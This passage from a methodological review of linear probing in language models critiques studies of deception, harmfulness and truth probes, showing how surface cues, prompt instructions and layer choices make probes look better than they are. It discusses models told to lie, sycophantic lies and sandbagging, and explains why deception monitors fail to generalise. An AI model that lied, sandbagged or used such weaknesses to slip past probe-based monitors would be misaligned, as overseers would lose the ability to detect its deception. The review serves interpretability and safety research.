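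The layer results also count against their conclusion. For judgement biases, accuracy averaged 99.82% over 80 layers, so every layer, including the first, must have scored at least about 86%. By their own criterion, high accuracy in early layers is a warning sign. Training the probe on one wording of the guidance and testing it on another would be more informative.

### Changes of style

In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The models were told to be honest or to lie when answering 1,000 factual questions, and the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998. Kumar then told the models to answer in one of eight styles, such as a pirate's, a child's or a robot's. The average AUROC fell to 0.652 for the 1B model, 0.759 for 4B, 0.609 for 12B and 0.485 for 27B.

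Kumar argues that the probes had learned small stylistic differences between honest and false answers, and that larger models remove those differences by following a style instruction more faithfully. Adding four styles to the training data raised the average AUROC on the other four styles to 0.979 for the 4B model and 0.983 for the 27B model. Kumar concludes that narrow training data was the only cause of the failure at 27B.

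The change of layer seems to have mattered more than the added styles. The second experiment used layer 34 of the 27B model instead of layer 27. At layer 34, the probe trained without any added styles averaged 0.921 on the four test styles, compared with 0.485 at layer 27. Adding styles raised the average by only another 0.062. Something else may also have changed between the experiments, because the 4B scores rose too and Kumar reports no change of layer for that model.

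The original data could hardly have shown that layer 34 was more robust, because many layers were nearly tied. The 95% interval for the best layer of the 27B model ran from layer 9 to layer 61. A validation set with several styles would have helped to distinguish the layers.

Kumar also checked whether the probes actually detect lies. In 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" examples, the model gave the correct answer despite the instruction to lie. The 27B probe scored 0.998 on these examples and 1.000 on successful lies, and the 4B probe scored 0.999 and 0.998. The probes evidently detected the instruction, whether or not the model obeyed it.

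### Texts from different sources

Maruyama and Pace studied harmfulness in Olmo 3 7B, an open model whose developers released copies saved throughout its training. They took harmful prompts in seven categories, such as violence and financial crime, from the BeaverTails dataset and harmless prompts from the Alpaca dataset. They computed a difference-of-means direction for each category in 39 copies of the model.

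The AUROC was already about 0.9 or higher near initialisation, when the model had learned almost nothing. Even random weights give each word its own vector, so a probe can separate texts that use different words. Holding out a category would not have removed this cue, because every category compares the same two datasets.

When Maruyama and Pace had a language model reword the test prompts, the scores from early in training fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. Scores rose as training continued and were high in the final models, which is some evidence that the later models represent more than vocabulary.

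Sentence structure was another cue. Maruyama and Pace tested harmless prompts that other researchers had made from harmful ones by replacing the dangerous content but keeping the structure. On these prompts, the untrained model scored only about 0.5 to 0.7. Paraphrasing only the harmless prompts raised the early scores again. Maruyama and Pace present the work as exploratory.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examines directions selected by Cohen's d. The directions come from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, out of many thousands. Ma and colleagues used d to rank the features by how much more strongly they responded to texts with written reasoning than to general web text, and kept the top 100 for each combination of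 model, layer and dataset. The average d of these features ranged from 0.675 to 1.043.

For each feature, Ma and colleagues then inserted a few words that strongly activated it into web text that contained no reasoning. Depending on the combination, this activated 45% to 90% of the features with a shift of at least d = 0.2, and 23% to 66% with a shift of at least 0.8. They counted the strongest result among several ways of inserting the words, which inflates the lower figures somewhat.

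For 248 of the remaining features, a language model wrote counterexamples: texts without reasoning that activated the feature, and paraphrased reasoning that did not. None of the 248 met Ma and colleagues' criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. The criteria are strict, so a feature that tracked reasoning imperfectly would also fail. The result also applies only to single features. Ma and colleagues note that information about reasoning could be spread over many features, and a linear probe might still find it there.

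One suggested reason selection favours cues is that a word such as "wait" recurs in the same form, while reasoning varies from text to text. Training penalises a sparse autoencoder for each feature it uses, so it tends to keep the stable word and lose the variation in reasoning.

### How much can the text alone predict?

A bag-of-words baseline is a classifier that uses how often each word occurs but not word order. Most studies weight the counts by TF-IDF, which gives less weight to words that occur in many texts. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) sets a useful rule that a probe is evidence of internal information only if it beats both a text classifier and always giving the most common answer.

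The baseline should use the same folds as the probe, and it can include features besides words. *Represented but misread* (2026) adds character sequences and 14 statistics such as text length and punctuation. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) also tests character count alone.

Comparing a probe with chance can make it look far better than it is. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026), chance was 16.7% for sorting questions by the type of thinking they require, but a word-based classifier reached 73%. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a text classifier had an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.97 on Gemma's responses, and the probe's was only 0.01 to 0.03 higher. On Llama's responses, the probe's AUROC was 0.03 to 0.08 higher than the text classifier's.

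Other probes clearly beat the text baseline. For sentiment, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.83 for word counts, which can't represent how "not" changes the meaning of "bad". *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested probes for the capabilities a query requires, using 220 queries with misleading wording. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probes beat a bag of words by 12 to 23 percentage points. This is stronger evidence than a lead on ordinary queries, because the wording suggested the wrong answer.

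The baseline has to receive all the text that the model received. Kumar's text classifier had an AUROC of only about 0.48 to 0.56, and Kumar takes the probes' much higher scores as a sign that they detect more than surface features. But the classifier probably didn't see the system prompt, since the instruction to lie would have given the answer away. The model did see the system prompt, so the probes could detect that instruction.

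#### Probes on the embeddings

A word-count classifier treats "glorious" and "wonderful" as unrelated words. A probe can therefore beat it on new vocabulary just by using the model's embeddings, in which similar words tend to have similar vectors. A probe on the average embedding of all tokens shows how much these embeddings contribute to the probe's advantage.

*A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment* (Leung, 2026) gives an example with Gemma 3 1B. The probe had to tell positive adjectives from negative ones in fixed sentences. It had 100% accuracy at the embedding layer, even though no adjective in the test set appeared in training. An untrained model probably wouldn't reveal this cue, because its random embeddings don't place similar words together.

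Leung then changed the task so that no single word gave the answer. "Wonderful" and "not terrible" were positive, while "terrible" and "not wonderful" were negative. A linear classifier on word counts cannot solve this. If a, t and n are its weights for "wonderful", "terrible" and "not", and b is a constant, the two positive phrases require

a + b > 0 and t + n + b > 0

and the two negative ones require

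t + b < 0 and a + n + b < 0

Adding each pair gives a + t + n + 2b > 0 and a + t + n + 2b < 0, a contradiction. The probe scored 50% at the embedding layer and reached 100% by layer 8, so the early layers had combined the adjective with the negation, which the first task could not have shown.

Matched pairs reduce misleading cues but may not remove them. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) wrote 200 sentence pairs, such as one about a lie told "to protect" or "to humiliate" a brother. A classifier based on counts of individual words still had 63% accuracy on new pairs, because words such as "humiliate" recur on the same side of the pairs. Reblitz-Richardson therefore also trained the probe on three kinds of sentence and tested it on a fourth that shared almost none of their contrast words.

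### Why shuffled labels miss surface cues

Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). For a probe that predicts parts of speech, the researcher gives each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and relabels the whole dataset accordingly. If "walk" is randomly assigned "adjective", it is an adjective in every sentence, in both the training and test data. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising words. Selectivity is the difference between its two scores:

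selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Low selectivity means memorisation could explain much of the score on the real task. An ordinary shuffle, such as Frank's, gives each example its own random label, so test accuracy should be near chance.

Neither control detects a surface cue, because randomising the labels breaks their link with the cue as well as with the concept. Suppose every lie contains the word "fiction". A probe for that word gets 100% with the real labels and about 50% with random ones. A probe for deception would get the same two scores.

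In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe sorted texts into ten emotions with 63.6% accuracy. Word counts alone gave 54.6% and a probe on the embeddings gave 54.5%, so the later layers added only about 9 points. Shuffled labels gave 10.6%, about chance, so a comparison with that control alone might suggest that the probe had found over 50 points of internal information.

The first design by Huang and colleagues also passed its shuffled-label tests, with a reported p-value below 0.001 on every dataset, although counting over their 50 shuffles cannot give a p-value below about 0.02. The probes had found a real signal, but it came from the extra instruction.

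Selectivity was high in Leung's first task too, with a peak of 0.73. The control probe was therefore right at most 27% of the time, well below the 50% expected by chance with two equally common classes. A single shuffle can partly reverse the labels by luck, so researchers should average over many shuffles.

Shuffling labels can expose a misleading cue if the researcher knows which cue to look for. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which steps in a model's written reasoning contain enough information to recover the right answer. Earlier steps were more likely to contain enough, so the probes could have relied on position. The researchers shuffled labels only among steps at the same position, which preserved the link between position and label but broke all others. The probes trained on the real labels beat these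 controls by an average AUROC of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone doesn't explain their success.

The same method works for length if the researcher shuffles labels among texts of similar length. But it requires both labels to occur at each value of the cue. In Nyoma's first experiment, all role-play prompts were labeled as lies and all plain questions as honest, so shuffling within each template would leave every label unchanged.

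### Can a shared cue be part of the concept?

Some researchers reply that a cue shared by all topics may be part of the concept. Nyoma argues that the experiment defines deception through the template, and that a signature of it that works across topics is still informative. Kumar suggests that the probes may detect an intent to deceive, which would be useful for monitoring even when the model gives the right answer. Ma and colleagues don't treat verbal cues and reasoning as opposites, because the two often occur together.

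The reply is reasonable for some cues. Requests for help with a bomb usually mention explosives, and a harmfulness probe should respond to that. The reply is much weaker when the cue is the dataset a prompt comes from, which has nothing to do with harm. A role-play instruction is also a poor indicator of deception, since a model can play a character and still answer truthfully.

Examples that separate the cue from the concept can show which one a probe detects. For Nyoma's probe, these would be honest answers within the fiction game and lies outside it. Kumar's failed lies separate the instruction from the false answer, and they show that the probe's scores track the instruction. To support a claim about intent, the probe would also have to give low scores to prompts that mention lying without asking for it, such as a request to summarise a story about a liar. It would also have to detect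 lies that no prompt asked for, which Kumar's data do not include.

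## When does a probe result support the claim that a model encodes a concept?

Whether a probe result supports this claim depends on what the researcher means by "encodes". A high score on topics the probe was not trained on shows that the activations vary with the label in a way that generalizes across topics, but the model may not use this information when it produces an answer. A low score is also ambiguous, because a probe can fail on a new topic even when the concept is easy to decode from the activations for that topic.

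### Five claims, from weakest to strongest

Between "the examples are separable" and "the model uses the concept" lie three different claims that papers often express with the same word.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The examples are separable | A perfect score on the training data | Whether random labels would do as well |
| The label can be read from new examples on known topics | A test score with pairs and duplicates kept together | Whether the probe has a separate rule for each topic |
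| The label can be read on new topics | A score on held-out topics, with the layer chosen without them | Whether the probe works on every topic or only on average |
| One direction serves all topics | One fixed direction that does nearly as well on each new topic as a probe trained on that topic | Whether the model uses the direction |
| The model uses that direction | A predictable change in behaviour when the researcher alters the activations along it | Which other behaviours depend on it |

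The third and fourth claims are easy to confuse. Leave-one-topic-out evaluation with ten topics trains ten probes, so a good average score supports the third claim even if the ten directions differ and one topic is at chance. Frank's scores on political prompts are evidence of this kind. To support the fourth claim, a researcher has to fix one direction at one layer and report its score on the worst topic as well as the average.

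The fifth claim can be true even if the fourth is false, because a model could use one direction for cities and another for chemistry. A probe can pass the tests for the first four claims by detecting a surface cue that predicts the label in every topic, so researchers have to rule out such cues separately.

### Four explanations for failure on a held-out topic

Accuracy can fall because the threshold is in the wrong place. Suppose a probe's scores average +1.5 for positive examples and −1.5 for negative ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each class. With a threshold at 0, its accuracy is 93%. Now suppose the vocabulary of a new topic adds 2 to every score. Nearly all positive examples are still above the threshold, but so are 69% of the negative ones, and accuracy drops to 65% if the classes are balanced. The AUROC within the topic is still 0.98. A high AUROC with low accuracy points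 to a misplaced threshold, which a few labelled examples from the new topic can correct. A monitor for unforeseen topics would still make these errors, because nobody would have labelled examples from those topics.

If the AUROC within the topic falls too, the next step is to train a probe on some of the held-out topic's examples and test it on others. If this probe also fails at every layer despite enough examples, the model probably has no linear encoding of the concept for that topic. A nonlinear encoding is still possible, but nonlinear probes need more data. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, small neural networks beat linear probes by more than 0.005 AUROC in only 4 of 72 comparisons, with 300 examples each.

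If the topic's own probe succeeds, the information is there, but the model may encode the concept separately for each topic, or the original probe may have had too few training topics to find a direction they share. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by varying the number of training topics, as in the earlier check for underfitting, while keeping the total number of examples the same. If the score rises towards that of the topic's own probe as topics are added, this suggests that there were too few, whereas a score that stays near chance suggests separate encodings.

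Training one probe on all the topics at once, including the one that failed, is not a substitute. As the earlier example of ten separate cues showed, a single set of weights can combine ten unrelated rules, and this still works when the activations are noisy. If the ten rules have perpendicular directions of length 1 and the noise has standard deviation σ, the sum of the directions gives, on every topic,

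d = 2 / (σ√10), compared with 2/σ for the topic's own probe

With σ = 0.3, d is 2.1 for the combined direction and 6.7 for each topic's own direction. The combined probe still has an AUROC of 0.93 on all ten topics, and with σ = 0.1 its AUROC is almost 1. A high AUROC for the combined probe therefore doesn't show that the topics share anything.

#### Choosing a subspace for deception probes

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) describes a deception probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that generalized poorly to some datasets. Yoo and Skapars trained the probe on role-play dialogues and tested it on three other deception datasets, two about insider trading and one about sandbagging. Its AUROC was 0.874 on one insider-trading dataset, 0.706 on the other and only 0.606 on sandbagging.

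They then reduced the activations to the 100 principal components along which the role-play data varied most. Probes trained on the target datasets in this reduced space scored 0.869 to 0.950. The reduced space therefore contained the relevant information, but the role-play probe had found a direction that did not generalize to the target datasets.

Next, they looked for a few components on which a probe trained only on role-play would transfer. One method added components one at a time, picking whichever most improved the score on labelled target examples. In the other method, which used no target data, a language model described each component from the role-play examples with the highest and lowest values on it, then rated how well the contrast would generalise. They used the 19 components that got the top rating in both of two runs as the input to a new probe.

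| Target dataset | All dimensions | Components rated by a language model | Components chosen with target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

Yoo and Skapars conclude from the last column that a small transferable subspace exists. They scored each selection of components on target examples that were not used to choose it, but the result could still be a coincidence. Even if the model encoded role-play and sandbagging in unrelated ways, about half of the 100 components would point the same way in both datasets by chance, and a search with target labels could pick those. Running the same search on a probe trained with shuffled role-play labels would show how much chance can contribute to the score.

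The middle column is better evidence for a shared direction because the selection used no target labels. It closed 78% of the gap between the other two columns on the insider-trading reports but only 25% on sandbagging, so separate encodings remain a reasonable explanation for sandbagging. All the results come from one model, one layer and one training dataset.

### When the sample is too small to show anything

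A score near chance may also mean that the test was too small. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* treats probing as a hypothesis test. If the scores carry no information about the labels, the AUROC on a separate test set averages 0.5, with standard deviation

σ₀ = √( (n₊ + n₋ + 1) / (12·n₊·n₋) )

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative test examples. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the true AUROC has to exceed 0.5 by about 2.49σ₀. Cross-validation raises the requirement, because the folds share training data and their errors are related. In simulations without any signal, the standard deviation was 1.17 to 1.31 times σ₀, so the researchers use 1.4σ₀ to be safe. The table applies both rules.

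| Examples per class | Detectable AUROC, separate test set | Detectable AUROC, cross-validation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| 50 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| 200 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

With 50 examples per class, a probe with a true AUROC of 0.6 will often look no better than chance. A paper that reports a null result should therefore give the smallest effect its experiment could have detected.

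The texts can also make a probe result misleading. The study used sentences that name a demographic group and neutral sentences with random labels. When every sentence named a group, the AUROC was 1.000 in all 24 combinations of six models and four kinds of group. When only 30% did, the AUROC for the same models fell to between 0.67 and 0.73.

A short calculation explains most of this drop. In a random pair of one positive and one negative text, both name a group 9% of the time, exactly one does 42% of the time, and neither does 49% of the time. A perfect probe ranks the first two kinds of pair correctly and can only guess on the third:

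0.09 + 0.42 + 0.49/2 = 0.755

No classifier can do better on these texts, so an AUROC of 0.7 does not mean that the model encodes gender weakly. For weaker signals, the study gives the smallest share α of marked texts that a test can detect:

α ≈ 2.05 × 2.49 / (s√n)

Here s is the Mahalanobis distance between the two marked classes, n is the number of test texts, and 2.49 again stands for 80% power at the 5% level. With s = 1 and n = 300, about 30% of the texts would have to name a group. The formula assumes the best possible direction, and trained probes in simulations needed a share about 2 to 2.5 times this minimum. When the share is below the limit, the researchers recommend calling a null result "underpowered" rather than "unbiased".

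These formulas treat examples as independent, so they are too optimistic for a claim about new topics. In the earlier example with ten topics, the standard error was 0.038. If AUROC varies between topics as much as accuracy did there, the average AUROC over new topics must be at least about 0.59 for the test to usually detect a difference from chance.

### Truth as a test case

Researchers have tested probes for truth on new topics, sentence forms, models and kinds of lie, and the claim their results support has changed several times. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a classifier on true and false statements about five topics and tested it on a sixth, using five layers each of OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b. Its success supported the claim that truth can be read on new topics, but not that truth lies along a single direction, because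 the classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) found that these classifiers failed on negated versions of the statements. Testing on held-out topics could not have revealed this failure, because "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" have the same topic. The failure limited the claim to affirmative statements and made it doubtful that the classifiers had detected truth at all.

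Marks and Tegmark (2023) used linear probes and found directions that transferred across topics and sentence structures. They chose where to probe with activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another to see which ones affect the output. Their result made it reasonable to claim that the model has a linear direction for the truth of simple factual statements, at least at the layers they examined.

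The probes might instead have detected how likely a sentence is to appear in text. Among negated statements, true ones tend to be less likely than false ones. In Llama-2-70B, the correlation between truth and likelihood was −0.63 for negated statements about cities and −0.89 for those about Spanish translations. In a comment on the comparison described next, one of the two reports that truth probes still often transferred to negated statements and that transfer improved with model size.

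#### How far does transfer reach?

That comparison, *How well do truth probes generalise?* (2024), covered many more formats, from statements about cities to questions about film reviews. It trained about 1,500 probes on Llama-2-13b-chat, using eight fitting methods, 18 datasets and ten layers, and tested each on all 18 datasets. It measured recovered accuracy, which is a probe's accuracy divided by that of the best probe trained on the test dataset itself. From layer 13 onward, 36% of the probes recovered more than 80%. The best was a difference-of-means probe at layer 21, which recovered 92.8% on average.

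These results made a shared direction more plausible, but recovered accuracy can look high for a poor probe. On a two-answer dataset where the best probe is only 62.5% accurate, random guessing is 50% accurate, which gives a recovered accuracy of 80%. The best overall probe was also selected using validation examples from the same 18 datasets, so 92.8% is not an estimate of its recovered accuracy on a new dataset.

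The comparison tested whether the datasets share a direction, but not whether they share a cut-off. For most datasets, it measured only whether the right answer to a question scored higher than the wrong one, and for two it used the best cut-off, chosen afterwards.

#### Why negation reverses some probes

Bürger and colleagues explained the failures on negated statements with two directions, a general one, t_G, and one that depends on whether the statement is negated, t_P. In a simplified form,

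activation = average + τ·(t_G + p·t_P)

where τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. A difference-of-means probe trained on affirmative statements finds the direction t_G + t_P. On negated statements, the average gap between true and false scores is then

2·(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = 2·(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

The probe works if t_G is longer than t_P and gives reversed answers if t_P is longer. It can therefore fail on negated statements even if the model has a general truth direction, which a researcher can find by including negated statements in the training data.

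Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, showed that the balance between the polarity direction and the general direction changes with depth. At layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the polarity direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues analysed, each explained about 33%. By the middle layers, the general direction explained more than the polarity direction. The formula predicts reversed answers in early layers, scores near chance around layer 12 and correct answers later. The measured pattern is similar. Probes trained on affirmative statements had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones in layers 4 to 10 and generalised well in the middle layers.

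The same probes were nearly perfect on new affirmative statements from layer 4 onward. Choosing the earliest layer with a top score on such statements would therefore select a probe that classifies true negated statements as false, so the validation data need to vary in sentence form as well as topic.

Poulis and colleagues also varied how hard statements were to check. Probes could detect truth at early layers for single facts about cities, but only at later layers for arithmetic and for counting, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. Probes trained on simple facts transferred much worse to statements that took a few more steps to check. Asking the model to judge whether a statement was correct also changed the truth directions, and could improve transfer between factual tasks. A claim that a model encodes truth therefore has to specify the layer,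 the task and the prompt.

#### Kinds of truth and kinds of lie

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, probes trained on any one kind worked well on the other four. They largely failed, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on sycophantic lies, in which the model drops its original answer to agree with a user, and on a dataset where the model was told to play a dishonest person. The low score on the dishonest-person dataset is partly due to its labels, which count true statements as lies when the user expects false ones.

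Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the datasets together, and it did well on every one. They take this as proof that a general truth direction exists and that the earlier probes had failed to find it. They are right that failed transfer doesn't rule out a shared direction, but joint training can succeed without one, as the calculation with ten perpendicular directions showed. They raise a similar possibility, that the general direction is a combination of specific ones. It would be more informative to leave sycophantic lies out of the joint training and then test the probe on them.

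They also propose a measure that predicts how well a probe will transfer:

similarity = w_AᵀΣw_B / ( √(w_AᵀΣw_A) · √(w_BᵀΣw_B) )

where w_A and w_B are the weights of two probes and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. The measure explained 98% of the variation in AUROC between datasets, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. This is less surprising than it sounds, because the formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test examples. The probe trained on the target dataset separates its classes almost perfectly, so agreeing with it is nearly the same as getting the labels right. The measure can still show that two directions with a low ordinary cosine give similar answers, but computing it requires labels from the new topic.

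The best-supported claim is therefore that, in several open models, a direction at the right layer can distinguish true from false factual statements on new topics, including negated statements. This is narrower than the claim that "the model encodes truth", and the evidence does not extend to every kind of lie or every version of a model. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, probes trained on factual, logical and fictional statements had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base model and 0.59 in the chat version.

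### Why neither control shows use

Holding out topics and choosing the layer by nested cross-validation do not test whether a model uses the direction a probe finds, because neither control takes the model's output into account. Suppose an engineer changed the weights after layer 20 so that a direction v in that layer's activations no longer affected the model's output. The activations at layer 20 would stay the same, and so would every probe score computed from them, with or without these controls.

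Amnesic probing does examine the model's output. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar et al., 2021) uses this method in the removal experiments on BERT mentioned earlier.

1. Train a linear probe for a property, such as part of speech, and scale its weight vector w to length 1.
2. Remove that direction from every activation: x′ = x − (w·x)w.
3. Train a new probe on what remains and remove its direction too. Repeat until a probe can do no better than guessing.
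4. Let the model continue from the altered activations and measure how much its word predictions change.
5. Remove the same number of random directions and compare.

If removing the property does more damage than removing random directions, the model was using the property or something correlated with it.

The method has two main weaknesses. If every harmful prompt in the data is about weapons, the method removes information about weapons along with harmfulness. If nothing changes after the removal, later layers may have recovered the information from other tokens, so a null result doesn't prove that the model ignores the property. Researchers can combine the method with topic holdout by finding the directions on some topics and measuring the damage on others. Damage on the held-out topics would suggest that the model uses a shared direction for them too.

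Steering experiments by Ying and colleagues suggest that the most general truth direction may not be the one the model uses. They added truth directions to activations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,024 factual questions. Directions specific to one dataset raised the log-odds of the correct answer over a wrong one by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered them by 0.07. These effects are small, about 5% and 7% in the odds, so they need to be compared with the effects of random directions. Using only factual questions also favours directions from factual datasets.

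Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, found a larger gap between how well a concept can be read from activations and how much the model uses it. They studied relations such as "Osaka is part of Japan" in five domains, including places, people and organisms, and learned linear maps for each domain that give every parent category a direction. They then tested whether the correct parent's direction matched an item best, and whether swapping one parent's direction for another's changed the model's answer. They ran these tests on branches left out of training, such as Asia and Africa when the maps were trained on the other continents.

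When Sakata and colleagues applied maps from one domain to another, reading accuracy stayed fairly high for many pairs of domains, but interventions succeeded much less often, and for some pairs almost never. They conclude that the features that affect predictions lie in domain-specific subspaces of about 150 to 250 dimensions. The subspaces also overlapped less between domains than within them, which supports this conclusion.

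Intervening along a direction tests it more strictly than reading from it. A reading is correct if the right parent scores higher than the others, so a rough direction can be enough. An intervention along the same rough direction pushes the activation partly the wrong way. Some of the drop between domains may therefore come from imprecise directions. The gap between reading accuracy and intervention success also appears within domains. For organisms, Qwen3 14B had a reading accuracy of 0.80 but an intervention success rate of only 0.12, while the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B had 0.90 and 0.65.

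### Does "encodes" require use?

Philosophers have proposed stricter criteria than most probing papers apply. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) sets three conditions for an activation to represent a property. The activation must carry information about the property, the model must use that information for its task, and misrepresentation must be possible, meaning that the activation can indicate the property when it is absent and cause the model to make a corresponding error.

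*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for saying that a model has something like a belief: its representation of truth should be accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects, and used by the model. Testing a probe on new topics gives evidence about accuracy and uniformity. Testing it on negated statements gives evidence about coherence, because a statement and its negation can't both be true. A probe's score alone is not evidence that the model uses the representation.

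There are good reasons to say that a model "encodes" a concept without requiring evidence that it uses the concept. Ying and colleagues define truth directions by decodability alone. A monitor only has to detect the concept, and its reliability on new topics matters whether or not the model uses the same direction. A model may also use a concept for some tasks and not others, so finding no effect on word prediction doesn't rule out an effect on another task.

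The main objection is that activations contain a lot of information simply because the model computes them from the text. A powerful enough classifier could recover many properties from the embeddings, including some that the model never computes. Using a linear probe and testing it on new topics reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. For instance, digits were easier to classify from the activations of Alain and Bengio's untrained network than from the raw images.

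Probe accuracy alone does not justify saying that a model "represents", "knows" or "believes" something, because these words lead readers to expect that the information guides what the model does. "Encodes" is defensible on weaker evidence if the paper defines it to mean that the concept is linearly decodable on new topics, names the range of topics and rules out the obvious surface cues. Whichever word it chooses, a paper that recommends steering or removing the probe's direction needs evidence that the model uses that direction.
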